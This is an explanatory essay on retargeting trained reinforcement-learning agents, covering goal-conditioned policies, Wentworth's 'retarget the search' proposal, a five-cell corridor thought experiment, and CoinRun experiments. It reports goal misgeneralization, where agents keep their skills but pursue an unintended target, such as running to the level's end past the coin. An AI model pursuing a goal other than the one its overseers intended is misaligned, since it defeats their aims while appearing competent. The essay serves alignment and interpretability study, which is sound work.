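# Agents that read their goal from the scene, and what this does to retargeting experiments

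## Two ways to change what a trained agent pursues

Retargeting means making a trained agent pursue a different goal without retraining it from scratch. The agent is a program, usually a neural network, that controls something step by step in an environment, such as a video game character, a simulated robot, or a mouse in an on-screen maze. Retargeting is useful partly because it lets one agent do different things on command. It also matters for safety, since an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal would be easier to correct if we could redirect its existing skills.

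There are two standard ways to change what a trained agent pursues. An experimenter can build the agent with a separate input for its goal and later change that input, or find whatever inside the network determines the agent's aim and overwrite it. Some agents fit neither pattern neatly, because they find their target by looking at the scene.

### Policies, observations and rewards

Most of the agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score called the reward. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent may also earn a reward. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the numbers that determine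 what it computes) to increase the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less.

Often the agent gets only an observation *o* of the state, such as the pixels on the screen or the patch of the world around it, and its policy is then π(a | o).

In the standard setting, a single reward function shapes the policy's weights during training but is not one of the policy's inputs. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, warn in a footnote against assuming that a trained agent optimises the reward. They say that reward changes the network and so affects how it generalises, but that this doesn't guarantee the agent will keep seeking reward in unfamiliar situations. Once training stops, the agent's behaviour depends on its weights and what it observes, and it has no separate input for changing its goal.

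### Policies with a goal input

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), has such a knob. It receives a goal *g* alongside the state. In *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) the goals index a whole family of reward functions r(s, a, g), where ordinary reinforcement learning has the single r(s, a). At the start of a training episode the experimenter draws a goal, feeds it in, and scores the agent by that goal's reward. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, write the training objective as

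E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, g) ], with *g* drawn uniformly from the set of goals,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. What counts as a goal varies. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) it is a state to reach, while Matthews and colleagues allow any reward function, including one for something as loose as standing next to a tree.

The usual reference for giving a single network its goal as an input is *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). It starts from the value function V(s), which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and adds the goal as a second argument, V(s, g). In the simplest case, each goal is a state, and the agent earns 1 for entering it and 0 otherwise. This gives a simple policy of taking, in each state, the action with the highest value for the current goal. The most direct design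 joins state and goal into one long input. Another runs them through two separate networks and combines the results at the end.

The idea is older than that paper. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) gave an algorithm for goals that change from one moment to the next, and an architecture called Horde (2011) learned many value functions in parallel, one per goal. Schaul and colleagues added generalisation to goals the network had never trained on. In one experiment, they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24%, on a scale where random movement gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100%. New goals scattered among the old ones were easier. Retargeting through the goal input therefore works roughly within the range of the training goals.

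Schaul and colleagues also say that they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". In their experiments, the experimenter supplies the goals.

Keeping the goal separate lets the trainer reuse runs for other goals. Changing *g* does not change how the world moves, so a run that the agent made while heading for the supermarket can also serve as practice for reaching the dentist it passed. The trainer relabels the run with the new goal and recomputes the reward. Matthews and colleagues extend this by updating on every goal at once. Their network outputs action values for all goals instead of taking a goal as input, and the experimenter reads off the row for the current goal.

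*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), however, treats the pair (s, g) as one larger state, part of which stays constant during an episode. On that reading, π(a | s, g) is an ordinary policy with a longer input. Matthews and colleagues similarly conclude that unless the training method exploits the separation between state and goal, "a goal-conditioned environment is indistinguishable from a regular RL environment". So whether an agent counts as goal-conditioned depends partly on how someone has divided its input into state and goal.

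### Pointing an internal search at something new

An agent trained on a single reward has no *g* to swap. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed making the change inside the network instead, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, and Wentworth imagines having very good tools for it. He makes two assumptions. One is that trained networks form concepts much like the ones people use. The other is that a capable network contains a search process, something that looks for plans leading to a goal, and that this process would work for other goals too. The procedure then has three steps:

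1. Find the network's internal concept for the thing you want it to pursue (his candidates include the user's intention).
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that serve that concept.

If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, which is getting a system to pursue the target chosen for it. Wentworth acknowledges that the outer problem of choosing a good target would remain. He also expects complications, such as having to repeat the retargeting during training.

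*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. Such a search is retargetable, because giving it a different goal produces a different plan. Wentworth expects training to produce this kind of search partly because search is recursive. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will want a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento along the way, and one path-finder that accepts any pair of endpoints can find both. A single reusable process also takes up less of the network than many specialised ones, and Wentworth thinks training favours compact solutions.

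This is why people read successful retargeting as a sign of general-purpose search, though the inference is weaker than it looks. A network that does general-purpose search can be retargeted, but so can one that stores a memorised route for each of twenty goals and switches between them without searching. Evidence for search would have to come from goals that training never covered, or from examining the computation itself. Examining the computation is also difficult because, as *Searching for Search* points out, it isn't clear what counts as "search" beyond the textbook algorithms.

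In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that trained networks would work this way. Search takes a lot of computation, so he expects training to produce networks that rely on heuristics (rules of thumb for which plans are worth considering), and these may be specific to the goal the network was trained on. If the goal changes but the heuristics don't, the search considers the wrong plans. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. If its goal became maximising the largest number of pawns it ever holds, its evaluation of who is winning would stop helping, as would its table of solved endgames.

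Wentworth answered that many heuristics are specific to the environment and useful for any goal within it. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever square the agent is heading for. Shah eventually granted that a network with a separable search routine was plausible and that retargeting might work on it, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The dispute is about how much of an agent's skill remains useful when its goal changes. Mazes favour Wentworth's view, because knowing where the walls are helps with every destination.

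### Retargetability without goals

Turner and Tadepalli have a formal definition of retargetability, and it is far weaker than "contains a search". Take any decision procedure with a parameter θ, and two sets of possible outcomes, A and B. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks something in A. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one reshuffling φ of the parameter such that

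whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

In words: one fixed way of rearranging the parameter turns every case that favoured A into a case that favours B.

The running example is the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: the ghost eats the player, or the player reaches one of two fruits. Let A be the ghost and B the fruits, and let θ assign a utility to each outcome. An agent that maximises a utility of 10 for the ghost, 5 for one fruit and 0 for the other goes to the ghost. If the 10 and the 5 are swapped, it goes to the fruit that now has a utility of 10.

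θ need not be a goal. In another of their examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks the ghost if the number is 1 and the fruits otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number meets the definition. A procedure that ignores θ and picks among the three outcomes at random also qualifies, trivially, because it always favours the larger set. The procedure that fails is "stubborn", which picks the ghost whatever θ is.

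The definition also applies at a different level from Wentworth's proposal. For Turner and Tadepalli, retargetability "is a property of the policy training process". θ is typically the reward function, and each θ yields a newly trained agent. They use this to argue that, for most settings of θ, training will produce agents that keep their options open. Retargeting an existing agent is a different operation, and a training process could be highly retargetable even if none of the agents it produced could be given a new aim.

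### Where the change happens

There are two standard ways to retarget an existing agent. Retargeting through the goal input changes *g* and leaves the network unchanged. Retargeting through an internal goal representation changes the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) or weights that determine what the agent pursues, while the observation stays the same.

Whether a given network represents a goal internally is an empirical question. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The goal is easy to locate in some agents, such as PlaNet, which plans by imagining sequences of actions. PlaNet has one learned model of how the world moves and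 another of how much reward each state brings, so the reward model is the obvious place to edit. Most agents trained on pixels are a single network with no such division. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far those networks plan towards goals at all, though they cite evidence that the ingredients of such planning can appear.

An edit that changes the agent's goal should leave its skills intact. If the agent starts bumping into walls after someone overwrites its activations, the edit has damaged something, but that alone is weak evidence that the damaged part held the goal.

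### A mouse that sees the cheese

One example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The mouse is a neural network that receives an image of the maze. It was trained with a reward for reaching the cheese, which was in a different place each time. When the cheese is at the bottom left, the mouse goes there, and when the cheese is moved, the mouse goes somewhere else.

Moving the cheese changes where the mouse ends up without changing the network or a goal input, which this agent doesn't have. The cheese is a scene cue, something the agent observes in the world and uses to find its target. Read literally, Turner and Tadepalli's definition even allows the cheese's position to be θ. One can accurately say either that the mouse's goal moved with the cheese or that its goal was always the cheese.

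A mouse with a different training history shows why the distinction matters in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the maze competently, but it went to the top-right corner.

They call this goal misgeneralization: in a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but competently pursues something other than the intended goal. A mouse that got lost would instead show a failure of capability. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective, R′. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it is optimising some reward function or that it is a device running a fixed rule with no aim.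 Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and its path is more probable, on average, under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation.

From there one can infer only a probability distribution over candidates for R′. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, but for their purposes it was enough that a plausible objective existed.

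## Why an agent that reads its target from the scene fits both descriptions

The cheese-following mouse can be described in two ways. In the fixed-goal description, the mouse always wants the cheese, and the cheese's position is a fact about the maze. In the changing-goal description, the mouse wants a particular square, and it reads which one from the image. A small example shows why the two descriptions always predict the same behavior.

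### A corridor with five cells

This corridor is a made-up example, and nobody has trained an agent in it. It has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3, and the cheese lies in cell *c*, which can be any of the other four. The agent sees the whole corridor and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode ends when it reaches the cheese. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by γ = 0.9.

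In the fixed-goal description, the state is the pair (x, c), where x is the agent's cell, and the reward function never changes:

r(x, c) = 1 if x = c, and 0 otherwise.

In the changing-goal description, the state is just x. The agent has a goal-conditioned policy π(a | x, g) and earns a reward of 1 when x = g. It also has a reading rule that takes the image and returns g = c.

Suppose the cheese is in cell 5. If the agent goes right, it arrives on its second step, so the reward is worth 0.9. If it starts left and then turns back, it arrives on its fourth step and the reward is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. The best action is to go right. The other positions work the same way:

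| Cheese in cell | Value of starting left | Value of starting right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | left |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 | right |

The changing-goal description gives the same table. Once the reading rule has set g to c, "x = g" and "x = c" are the same condition, so the rewards, values and best actions all match. This holds for all 20 combinations of agent cell and cheese cell. If an experimenter moves the cheese from 5 to 1, both descriptions predict that the agent will now go left. Under the fixed-goal description, the move changes only the corridor, while under the changing-goal description it also changes the agent's goal from cell 5 to cell 1.

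This isn't a quirk of small corridors. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) gives a general recipe for turning a goal-conditioned problem into an ordinary one. The new states are pairs (s, g), and the new reward is

R\*((s, g), a, (s′, g)) = R((s, a, s′), g).

Actions change s as before and do not change g. A policy that is optimal for the ordinary problem is then also optimal for the goal-conditioned one. In the corridor, we can apply this construction in reverse. The cheese's cell is a part of the ordinary state that stays constant for the whole episode, so we can take it out of the state and call it the goal.

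This depends on the cheese staying put. Suppose it starts in cell 2 and always jumps to cell 5 while the agent makes its first move. An agent that maximises the fixed reward goes right immediately and reaches the cheese in two steps. An agent that reads g = 2 from the first image goes left, then reads g = 5 from the next image and has to turn around. The changing-goal description would fit again if the reading rule returned the cell where the cheese is going to be.

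### Overwriting the variable that holds the cheese's position

We can't tell the two descriptions apart by watching the agent from outside, so it is natural to look inside. Suppose the agent's network has two stages. Perception writes the cheese's cell into an internal variable *m*, and control moves the agent towards the cell stored in *m*. The cheese is in cell 5. An experimenter makes an activation edit, overwriting *m* with 1 at every step, and the agent walks left to cell 1, where there is no cheese.

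Both descriptions still fit after the edit, even though it changes only the agent and leaves the corridor and the image as they were. In the fixed-goal description, the agent is still after the cheese but now has a false belief about where it is. In the changing-goal description, the agent has a new goal, cell 1, and has achieved it.

A briefer edit doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. If the experimenter overwrites *m* for the first step only, the agent moves to cell 2, perception writes 5 into *m* again, and the agent turns round and walks to the cheese. The agent could have corrected a mistake or regained its old goal.

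The edit shows that control reads *m*, but not whether *m* describes the corridor or is an instruction. The dispute over channel 55, a set of activations that tracks the cheese in a maze-solving network, is about the same question.

Philosophers of language have run into the same problem with very simple signals. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, start from a model that David Lewis published in 1969. In this model, a sender sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver sees only the signs but can act. The sender's rule maps states to signs and the receiver's maps signs to acts, so together they map states to acts. The payoffs depend only on this combined mapping.

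Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code, with one lantern in the church tower if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences", and Revere would do the same thing on either reading. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes the signals that evolve in these games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives, and credits Lewis with noticing this earlier. In the corridor, perception is the sender, control is the receiver and *m* is the lantern.

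### States that describe and direct at once

So far we have asked whether *m* is a belief or a goal. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that some states are both, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when it's a shopping list and in the list when it's an inventory. Millikan calls a representation directive when its function is to guide whatever uses it into making the world match. She calls a representation descriptive when the world must already match it for its user to do its job properly by following it. By "function" she means, roughly, what things of that type have done that explains why they keep being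 reproduced.

A hen's food call fits both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive, with a content like "come here now and eat". But the call helps the chicks only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also descriptive, with the content "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to action ("where the hen finds food, there the chick will go"), without the chick inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

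Millikan's closest parallel to the corridor is a honeybee. There is evidence that a bee has an inner map of its surroundings, and that watching another bee's dance makes it mark the location of nectar on that map. Millikan says that if the bee only uses the mark to fly to that location and collect the nectar, then the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee there. *m* is like that mark, since its only use is to send the agent to a cell.

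Millikan's account depends on a history of selection, and a network's training may count as one. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report the philosopher Brian Skyrms's point that models of natural selection also fit other processes that keep successful behaviour and drop unsuccessful behaviour, including reinforcement learning. Training kept the weights that write the cheese's cell into *m*, and the weights that walk the agent to the cell stored in *m*, because together they earned reward. On Millikan's definitions *m* then has two contents, a description, roughly "the cheese is in this cell", and a directive, roughly "go to this cell". When the experimenter overwrites *m* with 1, the description is false and the agent carries out the directive, so the false-belief verdict and the new-goal verdict are each right about one of the two contents.

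I find this the most natural account of the corridor agent, but it relies on *m* having only one use, just as Millikan's account of the bee does. In a footnote, she adds that a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where the bee knows from experience there is a large body of water. Something in the bee must be checking the dance against what it already knows, which makes the dance look more like a claim, which can be wrong, and less like a simple trigger.

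Millikan also argues that these two-sided states are more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which she expects evolved later. An animal with separate descriptions and goals has to combine them before it can use either, and that takes some capacity for inference. By the same reasoning, training a network only to walk to cheese does little to reward representing "where the cheese is" separately from "where to go", though a particular network might separate them anyway.

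### What a second use would settle

The tie breaks if the agent also uses *m* for something other than walking to the cheese. Suppose the corridor agent had also learned to avoid the cheese when a light is on, by going to the end of the corridor farthest from it. With the cheese in cell 5, *m* could now be one of two things. If it holds the cheese's position, it is 5 whether the light is on or off, and control decides what to do about it. If it holds the agent's destination, it is 5 when the agent is seeking and 1 when it is avoiding. The experimenter again overwrites *m* with 1:

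| Cheese in cell 5 | If *m* holds the cheese's position | If *m* holds the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking, no edit | goes to 5 | goes to 5 |
| Seeking, *m* set to 1 | goes to 1 | goes to 1 |
| Avoiding, no edit | goes to 1 | goes to 1 |
| Avoiding, *m* set to 1 | goes to 5 | goes to 1 |

Only the last row differs. An agent that misjudges where the cheese is will run into it while trying to get away, whereas an agent whose destination is cell 1 will go to cell 1.

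The agent's reports could serve the same purpose. If the agent had also learned to name the cheese's cell, and the edit made it both name cell 1 and walk there, then *m* would be working as a record of where the cheese is.

Work on signalling games supports this distinction. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reviews attempts to distinguish signals that are statements from signals that are commands. Huttegger proposed in 2007 that a signal is a command if the sender deliberates and the receiver simply acts, and a statement if the receiver has to work out what to do. Zollman objected that each message in Huttegger's game still conveys both the state of the world and the act, so the game lacks the asymmetry we expect between statements and commands.

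Zollman's 2011 model has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. In one kind of solution, the sender gives both receivers the same message and they respond to it differently. The message identifies the state of the world but not the act, so Zollman counts it as a statement. In the other kind, the sender gives the receivers different messages, and each performs the act that goes with its message. A single message then identifies the act but not the state, which makes it a command.

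The seeking and avoiding modes of the corridor agent correspond to the two receivers. If *m* holds the cheese's position, someone who reads 5 knows the cheese is in cell 5 but has to check the light to tell which way the agent will go. If *m* holds the destination, someone who reads 1 knows the agent will go left, but not whether the cheese is in cell 1 or cell 5.

Real networks could be messier than this. Chen simulated pairs of players learning a game by reinforcement, using messages with two parts. Among the pairs that learned to act correctly every time, only about a third developed a code in which each part tracked one feature of the situation. In the rest, at least some parts tracked no single feature. A trained network could likewise do both tasks perfectly without a variable that cleanly represents "the cheese's position" or "the destination".

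A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. If the agent walks to cell 1 but still names cell 5, *m* may well be a destination. But the network might hold two copies of the cheese's position, one for walking and one for naming, and the experimenter might have edited only the first. The test is also hard to run on an ordinary cheese-seeking mouse, which has no second use for its cheese variable. An experimenter would have to train the mouse to have one, and that training could separate position from destination when they weren't separate before.

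### Target location and goal kind

Part of the puzzle goes away once we separate two meanings of "goal". The target location is where the agent is heading in this episode, such as cell 5. The goal kind is the type of thing it seeks across episodes, such as cheese rather than water. In the corridor, the target location changes between episodes but the goal kind stays the same.

Under both descriptions, the agent always seeks cheese. The fixed-goal description includes this in the reward function, while the changing-goal description includes it in the rule for reading the target from the scene, which only ever picks out cheese. So the two descriptions mostly differ over what to call the goal.

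The distinction matters for anyone looking for a goal inside a network, because a common method is to compare activations on different inputs. Suppose two of the network's activations are the target's location and a code for the kind of goal, and the code for cheese is 7. They are (5, 7) when the cheese is in cell 5 and (1, 7) when it is in cell 1, so the difference is (4, 0). The difference shows the change in location, but the kind of goal cancels out. This will happen for every pair of training inputs, because the kind of goal never varied in training.

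Resampling, which replaces some of a network's activations with those it produces on another input, has the same problem. Activations from another cheese maze can supply a new target location but not a new kind of target. One also can't train a classifier to identify the kind of target when every example has the same label.

The network might have no separate code in its activations for the kind of goal. Its weights could make perception respond to cheese-coloured pixels and ignore everything else. Comparing inputs with and without cheese would then show that the network detects cheese, but it wouldn't reveal a setting that could be changed to "water". If an agent's goal input selects among kinds of thing, such as trees and water, the kind has varied in training, so comparing activations might reveal a code for it.

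An experimenter could change the corridor agent's kind of target by rewiring perception so that it writes the water's cell into *m*. With water in cell 1 and cheese in cell 5, the agent would go to the water. The same ambiguity would then arise about the kind of target, since the agent might now be after water or might be mistaking water for cheese. A second use would help here as well. If the rewired agent could also name what it sees, and it called the water "cheese", a mistake would be the better explanation.

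Training can also leave the kind of target undecided. Langosco and colleagues trained their mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner, so it could have learned to seek either the cheese or the corner and earned the same reward.

### Does an agent with one goal need general navigation?

The corridor agent's control stage works for any cell that *m* specifies. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah gave a reason to doubt that training would produce anything so general. He pictured a network that is one big search for a single built-in goal, and asked why training wouldn't fill that search with shortcuts specific to the goal. If he's right, a mouse that only ever seeks cheese might have no general navigation to redirect.

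This could happen in the corridor if the trainer only ever put the cheese in cells 4 and 5. Always going right would then earn the maximum reward, so the agent would not need to read the cheese's position, and there might be no *m* to overwrite. An agent that learned this would walk to the wrong end when the cheese was in cell 1.

Now suppose the trainer uses every cell. "Always go right" fails whenever the cheese is to the left, and any other rule that ignores the cheese also fails in some cases. The agent could memorise the right move for each of the 20 combinations of agent cell and cheese cell, or it could learn to step towards the cheese. With only five cells, we can't tell which it did. With 100 cells, the memorised list would need 9,900 entries, while the stepping rule would stay the same. Mazes favour learning a general rule even more, because the walls change as well as the cheese.

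So Shah's premise holds for the kind of goal but not for the target's location. An agent that seeks only cheese has still had to reach many different places, which gives reason to expect training to produce navigation that works for all of them. Wentworth's reply, that straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in a maze, is about locations.

I think Shah's objection still stands for new kinds of target. If the trainer always put the cheese in dead ends, a mouse could learn to consider only routes that finish in one. If someone then redirected it to a bowl of water halfway along a passage, it might have no suitable route. The same distinction applies to the Stockfish example. Stockfish copes with the opposing king standing on different squares in different games, but the commenter who raised the example was changing the kind of goal, from winning to accumulating pawns.

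The same commenter expected fairly strong pressure to specialise, because task-specific shortcuts tend to multiply an algorithm's speed. How much that matters depends on the task, and in the corridor, knowing that the target is cheese doesn't shorten the walk.

The recursive search that Wentworth expects would need general navigation even in an agent with one goal. It would also complicate editing, because the network may hold several target locations at once, such as the cheese and a junction on the way to it. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost target and letting the search set the intermediate ones. In a maze, if an experimenter overwrote an intermediate target by mistake, the mouse might take a detour and then continue to the cheese.

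## CoinRun: an agent that sees the coin and runs past it

If the trainer in the corridor example only puts the cheese in cells 4 and 5, the agent can earn full reward by always going right. Something similar happened in CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen.

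CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply of new ones is practically unlimited.

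### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the coin-moving experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. They trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The network outputs a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture.

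As with the mouse whose cheese was always in the corner, the reward could not favour the object over the place.

Koch and colleagues then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in random but reachable places. It still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin on the way. They counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from objective failures, in which it misses the coin and reaches the end.

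Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%, so most of the agent's success can be explained by travelling right. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead stops. In one level their agent missed the coin, reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping on the spot, with the coin visible behind it.

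*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the cleanest control, which made the coin invisible. Averaged over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, the agent earned nearly the same reward as it did when the coin was visible. If seeing the coin makes no difference to how often the agent gets it, the agent is getting it by accident. The paper's page of *CoinRun videos* has randomly selected clips in which the agent dodges monsters, runs past the coin and keeps going until time runs out.

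### The end of the level, or just right?

In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials. This fits the simpler goal of moving right better than the goal of reaching the wall. Most retellings, including *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), instead give the agent's goal as reaching the end of the level.

The critic behaved differently from the actor. Its value estimate did not respond to the coin (n = 950) but did respond to the wall. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same project, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) followed the estimate through one run with the coin moved. They thought it might react to the coin a little, but it rose far more when the far wall came into reach. The critic doesn't choose the actions, so the two outputs need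 not agree. This is a problem for anyone trying to find the agent's goal by looking at what the critic values, since editing the critic might leave the agent's route unchanged.

Koch and colleagues suggest that training settles on moving right because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent mostly has to press one direction. The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a related guess, that a simple goal takes fewer of the network's weights to specify and leaves the others free to vary. More settings of the weights would then produce that goal, so training would be more likely to land on one of them. Its two writers ran no experiment, and a commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

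### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

The preference for moving right was easy to weaken. Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, and tested all of them with the coin always placed randomly. Objective failures became rarer as the percentage rose. Adam Shimi, commenting under the forum post, read the chart as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more common, and guessed that these agents had learned that going right wasn't enough before they had learned to do anything better.

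Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, placing it at random 80, 90 or 100% of the way along the level. An agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, including parts where no coin had appeared during training.

The coin is a scene cue for that agent. The agent's behaviour fits both descriptions from the corridor. It differs from the original CoinRun agent just in its training levels, and those differ only slightly.

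### What ignoring a cue shows

The designers saw the coin as the goal signal because the reward depended on it, but for the agent's policy it was part of the scenery. Moving it therefore didn't give the agent a new goal to follow or refuse. The experiment shows that the policy doesn't use the coin's position to decide where to go, but not that the agent has no goal that someone could redirect.

Two networks could both run past the coin for different reasons. One has a reflex to press right and jump when something is in the way. The other works like the corridor agent, except that its weights always set the target variable *m* to a place far to the right. Each would score the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, and both might walk through a permeable wall. Moving the coin can't distinguish them, however many levels one tries. But an activation edit could send the second network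 to a ledge in the middle of the level, while the first has no target to overwrite.

Koch and colleagues say they don't assume that the agent represents its objective explicitly. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to meet some objective.

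The agent could detect the coin and still run past it because the detector's output never reaches the choice of action. Or the detector could work only near the end wall, where training always put the coin, and miss it elsewhere. Both would produce the same behavior, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a different CoinRun agent. They trained it for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game, which generated each level from scratch and always put the coin at the end. The agent saw a 64 by 64 pixel image, had no memory, and failed about one level in 200. Langosco and colleagues used a slightly different version of the game, from a later collection called Procgen.

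Their method was to ask which activations in a middle layer contributed to the critic's estimate, and then to compress those contributions into a few directions. Each direction turned out to correspond roughly to a kind of object, such as a buzzsaw, a coin or an enemy moving left. To blind the agent to one kind, they took its direction *v* and multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

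where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the signal that lies along *v* and passes on the rest. In practice it came close to deleting the next layer's connections from a single channel. Unlike an activation edit, it changes the weights, so the blindness is permanent.

They ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage that the agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
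|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mostly damaged only the skill it targeted, although the second also raised deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the edit blinded the agent to them only partly. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did when the buzzsaws were visible.

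This is good evidence that a small edit can stop an agent from responding to one thing, but much weaker evidence about goals. Hilton and colleagues edited hazard detection and never blinded the agent to the coin. Blinding it to the coin might have changed little on their levels, because an agent that runs right gets the coin whether or not it detects it.

They did find a direction that responded strongly to coins, and a visible coin usually raised the critic's estimate. But they warn against reading too much into such scores, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same effect. So these levels don't determine how much weight the critic gives the coin, just as they don't determine the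 agent's objective.

jbkjr and Langosco tried to settle this by applying the same tools to levels with the coin moved. There, the coin generally stopped counting as good news. No single direction picked out coins any longer, although several included them, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called the results somewhat inconclusive and concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on context.

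Jacob Hilton commented that the test changed more than the coin's position, because the network came from the original game and the test levels from the Procgen version. The researchers had also used the moved-coin levels to choose which directions to examine, so they could have missed a coin direction whose effect had only weakened. A weaker effect could mean that the early layers detect the coin less well or that the later layers give it less weight, and he expected a mixture of both. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

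### Getting an agent to follow the coin

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent after training. They let it explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward, and saved the pictures from the first 50 steps of each level. Their algorithm, ACE, then compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one amounting to "get to the right" and the other to "get the coin".

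A "prudent" version of the agent trained on the average of the two candidate rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For the other version, a person looked at one typical high-reward picture for each candidate and chose the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent had stayed stuck against the wall.

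Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as solving the CoinRun challenge, since the agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They also say that the method uses no new reward information, but the person's choice between the two pictures is information about the reward, even if it is only one bit. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

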